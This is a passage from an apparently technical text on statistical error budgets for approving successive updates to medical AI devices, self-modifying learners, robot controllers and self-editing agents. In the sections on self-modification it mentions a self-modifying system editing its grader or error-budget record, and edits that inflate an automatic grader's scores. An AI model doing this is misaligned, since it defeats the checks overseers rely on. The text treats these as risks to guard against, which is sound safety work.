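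Comparing every candidate with the original version prevents a decline far below the original, but it doesn't protect later improvements. If the software has since reached 85% on both endpoints, a candidate with 76% sensitivity and 81% specificity is still acceptable compared with the original's 80% on both. Feng and colleagues therefore count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* previously approved version. Under this definition, update 2 in the table is already a bad approval.

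### Several looks at one version

To release a clearly better version early, without waiting for the last patient's data, a manufacturer has to look at the data repeatedly and correct for those repeated looks. *Alpha-spending* originally meant such a correction in drug trials. The statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets developed the method.

Before the trial, the researchers choose a function that sets how much of the permitted error they may use by the time they have collected a share $t$ of the planned data. The function rises from zero at $t = 0$ to the full alpha at $t = 1$. At each look, they may use the amount added since the previous look. They don't need to fix the number or dates of the looks in advance, provided the results so far don't influence when they look.

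Two functions are common. The Pocock-type function spends the error fairly evenly:

$$\alpha \ln\bigl(1 + (e-1)t\bigr).$$

The O'Brien-Fleming-type function saves nearly all of it for the end:

$$2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right],$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. For a one-sided test with a total of 5%, they release the error as follows.

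| Share of data collected | Pocock-type, total spent | O'Brien-Fleming-type, total spent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.79% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.10% | 0.56% |
| 75% | 4.14% | 2.36% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

At the second look, the Pocock-type function makes a further 1.31% available, so the researchers set the cut-off to give a useless drug exactly this chance of failing the first look and passing the second. The p-value cut-off can be higher than 1.31% because the second look includes all the data from the first, so many of the useless drugs that would pass now have already passed. In Pocock's original design with four equally spaced looks, the cut-off is about 1.9% each time, higher than the 1.25% from dividing 5% equally. O'Brien and Fleming's original design has a cut-off of about 4.2% at the last look, so it loses little power if the trial runs to the end, but only an overwhelming effect can stop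 the trial early.

Repeated looks at one version all test the same hypothesis on growing data, so statisticians know how the results are related and can compute exact cut-offs. But each new version brings a new hypothesis, and the relation between tests of different versions is usually unknown, so the lifetime error budget has to rely on the cruder union bound. Feng and colleagues first give each version a test level from the lifetime budget, then use a spending function to divide that level among the looks at that version.

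### Limiting the number of bad approvals

The first of their two policies limits the expected number of bad approvals. Suppose a manufacturer submits a new version every month. The policy tests whether each new version is an acceptable update to every version approved so far. The test uses only patient data collected after that version was submitted, which avoids the problems of reusing test data. The policy checks the results each month until the version passes or reaches a maximum waiting time, for example five months.

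The policy can approve one version while another is still being tested. If it approves the March version in May, the April version, which is still waiting, must then be acceptable compared with the March version too. The policy therefore plans comparisons with all pending versions from the start, and uses them if those versions are approved.

A single version may thus face many comparisons, but the policy doesn't divide its test level among them. It uses *gate-keeping*, testing the hypotheses in a fixed order from the oldest reference version to the newest, each at the full level, and stopping at the first failure. Suppose the candidate is actually unacceptable compared with the third and fifth versions in the order. The procedure can make a false rejection only if it wrongly rejects the third hypothesis, and the chance of that is at most the level of that one test. The argument for gates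 with many criteria is similar, since there too a bad version must pass a test that it ought to fail. Starting with the oldest version improves the chance of approval if the software has been getting better, because old versions are easier to beat.

The policy then has to set the level for each new version. It looks at a moving window of the last $W$ time points and keeps the sum of the levels in that window within a fixed limit:

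$$\sum_{\text{tests in the window}} \alpha_t \le \alpha.$$

Feng and colleagues add up the error probabilities, as in the union bound, to prove that the expected number of bad approvals in any window is at most $\alpha$. The chance of one or more bad approvals in that window is therefore also at most $\alpha$.

The simulations use a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 time points. Dividing the limit evenly gives each version a level of about 1.3%. When a test drops out of the window, its share becomes available again, so the fiftieth version can have the same level as the first. If the manufacturer instead set a lifetime limit of 20% and halved the level each time, the twelfth version would have a level of 0.005%.

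But this budget limits bad approvals only within each window. With monthly versions, ten years contain eight separate windows of 15 months, so the expected number of bad approvals could reach 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If every window used its full 20% and the windows were independent, the chance of at least one bad approval in ten years would be 83%. An infinitely long window would turn the limit into a lifetime budget, but the levels would then shrink towards zero. A window of a single time point would hardly limit bad approvals over the long run. Feng and colleagues recommend a length in between but give no formula for choosing it. For a safety gate, the choice should depend on how long a bad release would remain in use and whether the developer could undo the harm.

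### Earning error budget through proven improvements

The second policy is for a manufacturer whose software should improve on average and can tolerate an occasional step back. It allows more bad approvals if the software has made more proven progress. To measure progress, the policy keeps a second list of versions, the *benchmarks*. A new benchmark must be an approved version that has also proved superior to the previous benchmark, with a margin of zero. The policy then limits

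$$\frac{E[\text{bad approvals in the window}]}{E[1 + \text{new benchmarks in the window}]} \le \alpha.$$

The test levels in the window may add up to at most $\alpha$ multiplied by one more than the number of new benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2 and three new benchmarks, the total may be 0.8, four times what the first policy allows. A manufacturer that proves no improvements gets 0.2, the same as under the first policy. Since a benchmark can also be a mistake, the policy limits the ratio of bad benchmarks in the same way, with a separate budget.

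This policy resembles online false discovery rate control but differs in two ways. The false discovery rate is the expected value of a ratio, whereas this policy limits a ratio of two expected values. Feng and colleagues chose the latter because it needs weaker assumptions. The policy also uses a different denominator. An ordinary false discovery rate divides by the number of approvals, which a manufacturer could easily inflate.

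Suppose a model flags a scan when its risk score exceeds a threshold. At one threshold it has 82% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and at a slightly higher one it has 80% and 82%. With a five-point margin, each setting is an acceptable update to the other, so the manufacturer could switch back and forth and collect correct approvals without improving the model. A comparison with all earlier approvals would reject an exact repeat, since no version is superior to itself, but the manufacturer could choose a slightly different threshold each time. If approvals counted toward the permitted total, twenty of them would raise it from 0.2 to 4.2. The test could then become so lenient that a harmful version would probably pass. Switching creates no new benchmarks, however, because neither setting is superior to the other with a zero margin.

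Any release gate that increases the error budget based on past releases has this weakness if it counts trivial releases, and AI developers can produce trivial versions with almost no effort.

Feng and colleagues note that if every change raises or lowers performance by the same amount, a ratio below one half means that the current version is no worse than the first. Safety failures rarely fit that assumption. For example, five small gains in accuracy may not make up for one version that misses strokes in a particular group of patients.

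### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated software with two endpoints, sensitivity and specificity, and a margin of five points on each. They compared six policies and ran each setting 50 times:

- *Approve all* accepts every update.
- *Reset* tests each update at level 0.05 against the latest approved version.
- *Baseline* tests each update at level 0.05 against the original version.
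- The *count policy* limits bad approvals to 0.2 per window of 15 time points.
- The *ratio policy* uses the same window and a limit of 0.2 for both of its ratios.
- *No updates* keeps the original.

All the tests used Pocock-type spending. The simulated manufacturers behaved in four ways. The first submitted gradually worse versions over 200 time points, with the same step sizes as in the table of declining versions above. The second ran for 100 time points, improving its software for the first 15 and then alternating between periods of decline and improvement. The third retrained the same simple model on growing data over 40 time points. The fourth submitted a version four points better than the current one on both endpoints at each of 20 time points. The table gives the average sensitivity over the whole run and, in parentheses, the average number of bad approvals in the worst window.

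| Policy | Gradual decline | Decline and improvement | Growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | not reported | 76.2% (15) | 92.2% (3.84) | 79.0% (0) |
| Reset | 76.1% (1.18) | 79.1% (0.02) | 84.0% (0.08) | 77.1% (0) |
| Baseline | 78.1% (0.06) | 76.6% (6.3) | 84.5% (0.10) | 77.9% (0) |
| Count policy | 78.4% (0) | 78.7% (0) | 82.5% (0.02) | 75.3% (0) |
| Ratio policy | 78.4% (0) | 78.7% (0) | 82.5% (0.04) | 75.7% (0) |
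| No updates | 78.8% (0) | 69.7% (0) | 57.4% (0) | 68.2% (0) |

The gradual decline confirms the arithmetic of bio-creep. Under the reset policy, sensitivity ended at 71.5% and specificity at 71.9%, compared with nearly 79% for the original. The count policy approved about one update per run and ended with both endpoints near 78%. Its definition should allow only one, since in a gradual decline the first update is acceptable but the second is worse than the original on both endpoints.

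In the other three settings, the reset policy had higher average sensitivity than both error-controlled policies because it tests at 5% instead of roughly 1.3%, so it approves good versions sooner. When versions alternately declined and improved, it gained 0.4 points over the count policy and made almost no bad approvals, because the declines were large enough for its tests to detect. The gain was 1.5 points with growing data and 1.8 with large improvements. The case for the stricter policies therefore depends on how likely a long series of small losses is, and a manufacturer under pressure to cut costs could produce such a series unintentionally.

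Even the policy of approving every update was best in two settings. With growing data, its average sensitivity was almost ten points higher than the count policy's, although all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%. The difference came entirely from the waiting time, during which patients used an older model. Never updating the original model was much worse, at 57.4%.

The ratio policy had little advantage over the count policy, even when every proposal was a large improvement. It provides extra budget only after a proposal is proven superior. With growing data, it often found at most one new benchmark within a window, which left little time to use the extra budget.

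The two controlled policies stayed far below their limit of 20%. With only 50 runs, zero bad approvals in a given window is consistent with a true probability of up to 5.8%, by the same calculation as for clean trials. Even 5.8% is well under the limit, so the policies were probably stricter than they needed to be. Feng and colleagues suggest further work on more efficient ways to spend the budget.

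### When patients change

The proofs assume that the patient population and the way of collecting data stay the same. But over several years, hospitals buy new scanners, treatments change and diseases become more or less common. How much these changes matter depends on whether they alter the ranking of the versions.

If all versions get better or worse together, an unacceptable update usually remains unacceptable. But the ordinary tests can lose some error control because they treat all the data as coming from one stable population. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each period separately and combining the results. In their simulation of a shared trend, the count policy made 0.02 bad approvals in the worst window, the same as with no trend.

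Much more damage occurs when the ranking of versions changes over time. In another simulation, every proposed version was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times, as might happen with a seasonal disease. The count policy approved some of these versions during their good periods. At the end of the run, sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version. That difference exaggerates the loss because performance rose and fell during the run, and the average gap was 2.5 points. Changing the test level doesn't fix this, since the data correctly showed which version was better at the time. A bad approval is also hard to define, because a version that looks bad this month may be the better one next month.

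The policies also require the right answers for recent patients. For a blood test that predicts cancer, another of the paper's examples, the manufacturer may have to wait up to 30 months for a diagnosis, and a positive result may change what doctors do in the meantime. Under an update policy with monthly checks, the manufacturer would have few recent diagnoses to use.

Since neither policy can give an indefinite guarantee without blocking many good updates, Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles updates in between. The review could also check whether the patient population has changed.

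### What the FDA asks for

Congress made the 2019 idea part of US law in 2022, when it added *predetermined change control plans* to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer submits a plan with its device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can release the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their expected impact. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may no longer be able to sell the device legally.

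The FDA's December 2024 edition of this guidance recommends that the manufacturer set the acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each change in advance, and compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Like any resubmission, each retest gives an unacceptable version another chance to pass.

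One hypothetical example in the FDA document closely matches the definition of an acceptable update. An updated patient monitor must show significantly fewer false alarms, while its sensitivity stays within a preset margin of the original device's. Comparing updates with the original prevents sensitivity from declining without limit.

Performance can still decline gradually when each update is compared with the latest version as well as the original. Suppose a device starts at 80% on both endpoints and improves to 90%. The manufacturer then makes a series of updates that each lose 2.5 points on one endpoint and gain 1.25 on the other, alternating which endpoint loses. After fourteen updates, both endpoints are down to 81.25%, yet each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor and with the original. Feng and colleagues' rule would block the second of these updates because it is worse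 on both endpoints than the version at 90%.

The law also limits gradual decline from one manufacturer's device to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device had a change control plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before the planned changes. But the FDA explains that once it clears a modified version in a later application, other devices can be compared with that version.

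Neither the 2024 edition nor the FDA's summary of the 2025 edition sets a limit on cumulative statistical error. The 2024 text does ask manufacturers to describe the "cumulative impact of implementing all modifications", but this refers to the combined effect of the changes on the device, not to the accumulated risk of wrong test results. It also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, but regular retraining may count as one of them. A device retrained monthly for five years would be tested sixty times. If each test had a significance level of 5% and every version were borderline unacceptable, about three versions would pass. The agency's reviewers could ask a manufacturer to account for this, but the 2024 edition leaves that decision to them.

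International regulators have since published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (IMDRF, 2026), which covers medical software in general. According to a summary by the US insurer Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the document assumes that the software keeps its original intended use throughout the planned changes. US rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before and after release. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on them within the following fiscal year and to finalise its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime.

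## Self-modifying learners and robot controllers: one error budget for all updates

Medical device manufacturers answer to FDA reviewers when they update a device, but a learning system that changes itself has no such outside check and can try far more changes than a person could review. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for neural networks, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and gives the system one error budget for all the changes it will ever make.

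The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent on a fixed score, such as the share of images it classifies correctly. Adopting a candidate that is worse than the incumbent or exactly as good is therefore an error, which Wu and colleagues call a *false commitment*. Their rule is stricter than the noninferiority tests for medical software, which tolerate small losses.

### Five steps for each update

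1. The system generates possible changes by any method and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes everything that the test depends on: the candidate, the incumbent, the score, the way of drawing examples and the test itself.
3. It opens a numbered attempt and permanently records the test level for it, before seeing any new results.
4. It scores both versions on fresh examples. If the test succeeds and the files still match the frozen ones, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the old version stays.
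5. It records the result and the level used, even if the attempt failed or crashed. The next proposal starts from whichever version is now in place.

Without the permanent record, a program that crashed during its seventh attempt could start counting from one again. It would then test the next candidate at the higher error level meant for the first attempt, and after enough restarts the total error could exceed any budget. Counting only successful updates would have the same effect. Confirming three candidates in one round requires three attempts or a joint test designed for that purpose. Screening on development data uses none of the budget, however many candidates it eliminates.

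The system must also distinguish between adopting a new model and adopting a new training setting. Suppose it finds that a lower learning rate, which makes training adjust the network in smaller steps, produces a better model. A test on fresh images can show that this model is better, but not that the lower rate will produce a better model next time, because training involves chance. To show that, the system would have to train many pairs of models, one at each rate, and compare them.

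### Why the errors stay within the budget

Let $\delta$ be the lifetime error budget and $\alpha_k$ the level of attempt $k$. Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the system adopts it. The test must have a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha_k$ given everything that happened before the attempt, including how the system chose the candidate. Then

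$$\Pr(\text{any false commitment}) \le \sum_k \Pr(H_k \cap A_k) \le \sum_k E[\alpha_k] = E\Bigl[\sum_k \alpha_k\Bigr] \le \delta.$$

The first inequality is the union bound. The second applies the test's guarantee to each possible history and averages over them. The last holds because the levels never add up to more than $\delta$.

The system may use each refusal to decide what to try next. The proof still holds because each candidate is fixed before the new examples arrive. The attempts also don't have to be independent.

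The proof requires a valid test within each attempt, and the test is not valid if the candidate has trained on the confirmation examples. The significance level for a test may depend on earlier results but not on the result of that test. A system that computed a p-value of 3% and then set the level at 3% would have no protection against error.

A self-modifying system could also break the guarantee by editing the program that grades it or the record of how much of its error budget it has used. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to test data and the budget record in a protected layer that no candidate can change. A change to that layer needs its own justification, so the method doesn't cover a system that can rewrite everything about itself.

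If the system makes no false commitment, every version it adopts is strictly better than the one before. With a 5% error budget, the chance that the score ever falls, and so the chance of bio-creep on that score, is at most 5%. But the score is an average and, like a composite endpoint, can improve while a serious harm gets worse. A developer can use the same budget to enforce a fixed safety limit by changing the null hypothesis from "no better than the incumbent" to "harm rate of 1% or more". Neither test guarantees progress, because a procedure that approves no updates also stays within the budget.

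### Four ways to spend 5%

The table compares four schedules for dividing a total error budget of 5%. The first divides it equally among twenty planned versions. The second gives version $k$ the share $1/[k(k+1)]$. These shares add up to one because each equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so the intermediate terms cancel. The third uses the share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, and these shares also add up to one because the sum of $1/k^2$ is $\pi^2/6$. The fourth halves the level with each new version. The number in parentheses is how many clean trials the zero-failure rule requires for a 1% harm limit.

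| Version | Equal shares | $1/[k(k+1)]$ | $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% (597) | 2.5% (368) | 3.04% (348) | 2.5% (368) |
| 2 | 0.25% (597) | 0.83% (477) | 0.76% (486) | 1.25% (437) |
| 5 | 0.25% (597) | 0.17% (637) | 0.12% (668) | 0.16% (643) |
| 10 | 0.25% (597) | 0.045% (766) | 0.030% (806) | 0.005% (988) |
| 20 | 0.25% (597) | 0.012% (900) | 0.008% (944) | 0.000005% (1,678) |
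| 50 | nothing left | 0.002% (1,079) | 0.001% (1,127) | almost zero (3,747) |

Under the second schedule, the level for the tenth version is 55 times stricter than for the first, but the number of trials only about doubles. Every tenfold reduction in the level adds about 229 trials. Halving requires more trials in the long run because it adds another 69 for every new version, while the second and third schedules add fewer each time.

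As with Bonferroni, the longer tests also reject more good versions. A version with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 69% chance of passing the 368-trial test for version one, but only a 46% chance of passing the 766-trial test for version ten. Its chance of passing the tenth test would rise to about 95% if the test used about 1,400 trials and allowed up to three harmful answers.

Equal shares are simplest if the developer knows how many versions will come. Otherwise the choice depends on how long the series is likely to be. In *Online control of the familywise error rate*, Tian and Ramdas (2020) proved that, for normally distributed data and levels proportional to $1/k^q$, the expected number of correct rejections over an unlimited series rises as $q$ falls towards one, so the levels should shrink slowly. In a series that ends early, a slow schedule leaves too much of the budget unused. The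 schedules in the table involve a similar trade-off, since halving allows a less strict test than $1/[k(k+1)]$ for the second version but requires a stricter one from the fifth.

An even slower schedule appears in Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{Z\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39.$$

With a 5% total, the formula gives lower levels than $1/[k(k+1)]$ from the second version until about the fiftieth. By the thousandth version its level is six times higher, but this only reduces the number of clean trials required from about 1,670 to 1,490. Sengupta also warns against replacing $Z$ with 2, because the levels then add up to 1.69 times the budget and a nominal 5% becomes 8.5%.

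### What confirmation and the shared budget each contribute

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a small problem with known answers. The system approximates 36 integrals with a standard formula, using one of seven settings for how finely to divide the interval. Its score is the share of integrals it computes to within a permitted error. In each round, it screens a nearby setting on eight randomly drawn integrals. If the setting looks better, the system can confirm it with up to 1,024 fresh draws. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule. The results below are for a permitted error of 0.001.

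| Rule | Runs with a false commitment | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation with a 5% lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run with a false commitment under screening alone included a truly harmful change. Even so, the final score was less than two points lower, since a later round could move back to a better setting. Confirmation prevented these errors at almost nine times the cost. (Zero errors in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%.)

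The lifetime budget added nothing here. Testing every candidate at 5%, with no correction for the number of tests, also produced no false commitments, and it scored slightly higher with less testing. With the permitted error reduced to 0.0001, screening alone made no false commitments either. All three rules that allowed updates then ended at 61.0%, and the lifetime budget used more than three times as many comparisons as screening.

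A second set of simulations compared the two confirmation rules. Some candidates improved the score, about a third had no effect, and others lowered it by 0.10. The system screened each candidate on four noisy observations and could use up to 512 more to confirm it. The table gives averages for two of the four settings, again with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

| Largest available gain | Confirmation rule | Runs with a false commitment | Good updates per run | Observations per run | Final score |
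|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% each time | 3.95% | 5.36 | 5,960 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Lifetime budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 7,135 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% each time | 3.95% | 1.30 | 6,524 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Lifetime budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,737 | 0.03 |

The lifetime budget reduced false commitments by a factor of about 26, but it had a higher cost and a lower final score. When gains were small, it also missed three quarters of the good updates. In the other two settings, where early progress made large gains more likely later, it again had a lower score and a higher cost.

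Nearly all the errors the correction prevented were harmless. Wu and colleagues found that 98.7% to 100% of the reduction in errors came from runs in which the system had adopted at least one change with no effect but no harmful changes. Under the uncorrected rule, at most one run in 2,000 included a harmful change. A change that lowers the score by 0.10 is much less likely to pass a test than one that leaves it the same.

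The uncorrected rule also made fewer errors than its nominal 5% level suggests. About twelve candidates per run had no effect, and just under a third of those passed screening, which left almost four tests per run. If each test had a 5% error rate, about 17% of runs would have had at least one error. Only 3.95% did, which implies an error rate of about 1% per test. A developer can't count on this, and the uncorrected rule doesn't guarantee any limit on error across the whole series.

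The simulations capped each test at 512 observations, which explains part of the lost progress. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing confirmation at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% at the stricter level for the tenth attempt. No test with 512 observations could have given it more than a 14.6% chance at that stricter level. The sample sizes needed without the cap are manageable. A formula in the paper gives about 2,030 observations for an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt and about 3,270 on the tenth. A system that keeps its sample fixed while the level shrinks will therefore stop improving much earlier than its error budget requires.

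### One real update and one refusal

Wu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on a real neural network, the image classifier ResNet-18, using photographs in 100 categories. They allowed two attempts. In each round they trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates, chose the best on development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool.

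| Attempt | Test level | Gain on development images | Gain on confirmation images | Only candidate right | Only incumbent right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.69 points | 11.95 points | 3,941 | 954 | Adopt |
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | 401 | 405 | Keep incumbent |

The test uses only the images on which the two models disagree. If the models were equally accurate, each would be right on about half of these images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 of 4,895, too many to plausibly be due to chance. The second was right on 401 of 806, for a p-value of about 57%. Its small gain on the development images disappeared on the new draws, as often happens when a system picks the best of several candidates.

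The first update raised accuracy on a third set of images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The rejected candidate was only 0.04 points more accurate than the version it would have replaced. Training took about four hours, while the two confirmation tests took only about a minute.

The run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but not that the budget is useful, since a plain 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. The run measured only accuracy on that pool of photographs. Wu and colleagues now treat an earlier run, which adopted two of 40 proposed changes, as only exploratory. When they rechecked the second change under assumptions about the original test, the evidence was too weak to support it. They have no long series of confirmed updates on a real network.

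### Passing the test level on after a release

Under plain alpha-spending, each test uses up its level whether the version passes or not. Tian and Ramdas describe a method called *online fallback* that recovers some of it. When a version passes, its level goes to the next test. In the simplest form,

$$\alpha_k = \gamma_k\,\delta + \begin{cases}\alpha_{k-1} & \text{if version } k-1 \text{ passed,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

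where $\gamma_k$ is the share from the schedule. With a 5% total and the shares $1/[k(k+1)]$, the first version is tested at 2.5%. If it passes, the second gets its own 0.83% plus the 2.5%, or 3.33%. If that passes too, the third gets 3.75%. But if the third then fails, the fourth has only its own 0.25%.

The guarantee is still 5% because only the first false release affects the familywise error rate. Every version released before then was acceptable, so testing it carried no risk of a false release, and the next test can reuse the level from that test. Like plain alpha-spending, the method works under any dependence between the tests.

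After nine releases in a row, the tenth version has a level of 4.5% and needs 308 clean trials instead of 766. A single refusal ends this advantage, even if the refused version was good. In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, online fallback was noticeably better than plain alpha-spending when the hypotheses that should be rejected were clustered at the start of the series, but hardly better when they were spread evenly. For a release gate, the clustered case corresponds to a developer whose early versions nearly all pass.

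Tian and Ramdas get much larger gains with *ADDIS-Spending*, which deducts from the budget only when the p-value falls in a middle band, for example between 25% and 50%. A version exactly on the threshold has a p-value in that band a quarter of the time, so the method deducts four times the test level when this happens, which is the right amount on average. Good versions usually have p-values below the band and clearly harmful ones above it, so they usually use no budget. In return, the first test in this example has only a quarter of its usual level. The method also needs independent p-values, or at least a known limit on how far back the dependence reaches. A developer that uses the same imperfect grader for every version can't guarantee either condition.

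### Robot controllers trained in simulation

A robot can practise dangerous manoeuvres in a simulator without damaging anything, but a controller that is safe there may be unsafe in the real world. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* presents Dejavu, a gate that accepts or rejects each controller in an unlimited series trained in simulation. A controller is acceptable if its expected penalty in the real environment is below a fixed threshold. The penalty might be one point for each moment a robot exceeds its speed limit, with later moments counting less.

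Dejavu tests a candidate controller before it runs on the real robot, using recordings of the incumbent, which has already been accepted as safe. If the incumbent turns left 20% of the time in some situation and the candidate would do so 30% of the time, a left turn there has a ratio of 1.5. Each recording is weighted by the product of these ratios over all its steps, and Dejavu uses the weighted recordings to estimate the candidate's cost. The estimate becomes unreliable if the two controllers behave very differently, so the training penalises candidates for differing too much from the incumbent.

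The gate uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper confidence bound that stays valid when checked repeatedly, so it can check the bound after every small batch of recordings and promote the candidate as soon as the bound is below the limit. If the simulator is inaccurate, more candidates fail or need more data, but the safety guarantee doesn't change.

The levels start from the shares $1/[k(k+1)]$ and use a form of online fallback modified to let Dejavu reuse data. When Dejavu refuses a candidate, the incumbent stays in place, so the existing recordings are just as useful for testing the next candidate. Dejavu tests that candidate on them first and collects more only if needed. After a promotion, it starts a new set of recordings with the new incumbent.

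Because the gate reuses recordings, it must fix all the levels for one incumbent before it collects any recordings. Otherwise the recordings could influence the levels of the tests that use them. Dejavu therefore divides each new share of the budget between the first candidate and a reserve for later ones, and the reserve is larger if refusals have been common.

With the paper's 7.5% budget for updates, the first share is 3.75%. The first candidate gets half of it, or 1.88%. If it fails, the next two get 0.94% and 0.31% from the reserve. If the first candidate passes, its 1.88% is added to part of the next share, which gives the first test with the new incumbent a level of 2.71%. The old reserve is then lost, because the calculation must count every test that could have used those recordings. In an endless series of promotions, the level would approach 4.8%, whereas with ordinary online fallback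 it would approach the full 7.5%.

This reuse is allowed only if the developer does not use the recordings, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose the next candidate for the same incumbent. A robotics team that trains only in simulation can meet this condition. A chatbot developer who reads the failed answers and corrects them would violate it, and would need fresh prompts or a method designed for adaptive reuse.

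The guarantee also depends on a safe first controller. In the experiments, the researchers tested it separately at 2.5%, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most 10% in total.

They ran three benchmarks, with twenty runs for each method. In one, a running robot had to stay under a speed limit; in another, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards; and in the third, an agent had to cross a small frozen lake. The "real" environments were also simulations, but their physics differed from those of the training simulator, which was deliberately too optimistic. On the lake, for example, the agent's moves succeeded 50% of the time in training and 30–40% of the time in the "real" version.

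The comparison included three other methods:

- CPO trains directly in the real environment and limits how badly each update can break the cost limit. It earned the highest rewards but often deployed unsafe controllers.
- SPiDR trains in simulation with a penalty for uncertainty and deploys without a test. It stayed safe but earned less than Dejavu, and the researchers had to tune the penalty for each environment.
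- HCPI tests each update at a constant 7.5%. It stayed safe but hardly improved.

Dejavu kept its unsafe deployments within the permitted rate on all three benchmarks and earned the most reward among the safe methods. HCPI did poorly, but it also trained its candidates differently and used a more conservative test, so its result doesn't show that a lifetime budget beats a constant level. Twenty runs are also too few to verify a 10% limit, because the true rate could be as high as 13.9% even if none of them had an unsafe deployment.

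Dejavu caps the weights of recordings because a few can be enormous. The proof assumes that the cap never takes effect, but in the experiments it removed about a fifth of the total weight on average for the running robot, and 8% and 2% on the other benchmarks. Capping makes a candidate look safer than it is. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these runs, so the researchers' separate measurements of each deployed controller's actual cost are better evidence.

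The method also assumes that the real environment stays the same and that separate recordings are independent. A robot whose joints wear out, or one that works for months without a reset, would violate this.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

Some AI agents rewrite their own prompts or change their own tools. Sengupta builds on Statistical Gödel Machines to test these edits. The system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower bound on the improvement, and accepts the edit if that bound is at or above a small negative tolerance. Unlike Statistical Gödel Machines, this test can approve an edit that makes the agent slightly worse, so small losses could accumulate over successive edits, a problem known as bio-creep.

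The gate also widens its margin because an edit can change the tasks and data that the agent later encounters. Sengupta leaves open whether the error guarantee still holds under this feedback. The live coding experiments don't help answer this, because they ran without the gate. One round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the other components together.

A different weakness is the grader. An edit might make an agent's answers sound more confident, and an automatic grader might then overrate them. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, reserves half of the error budget for this problem. For each candidate, the developer compares the automatic grader with a more trusted procedure, such as human review, on a separate sample. The gate then subtracts an upper bound on the grader's bias from the candidate's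 measured improvement. With $R$ metrics and a total budget $\alpha$, version $j$ gets the level

$$\frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}$$

for each metric's performance test and the same again for each check of the grader. The version number never restarts, not even after a rollback.

Dividing by $R$ makes all the bounds valid at once, but a release decision doesn't need the full correction. Lonkar requires an improvement on at least one main goal and no serious loss on any protected ability. As with Spotify's success metrics and guardrails, the correction only has to account for the number of main goals.

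In a simulation of 3,000 series of ten candidates each, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader overrated every candidate by 0.25. Without the correction, the gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 series. Each candidate had an even chance of being harmful, so about three series would have contained no harmful candidate, which means the gate failed in practically every series where it could. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 per metric made no difference, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

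With the correction, the gate accepted no harmful updates. It accepted about two thirds of the good ones with samples of 5,000, and all of them with 20,000. But for every candidate and every metric, half of each sample must be graded by the trusted procedure as well as the automatic grader. If that means human review, the correction could easily cost more than the rest of the test.

Lonkar also limits gradual decline. The gate compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, not with the latest update. A new reference must pass a *bridge test* against the old one, with its own share of the error budget. The developer can therefore see in advance how much decline the rules permit. Suppose each bridge test allows a loss of one point and each ordinary update a loss of two. After three changes of reference, the agent can be at most five points below the original (three from the bridge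 tests and two from an update), unless one of the tests was wrong.

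## How much improvement a fixed error budget allows

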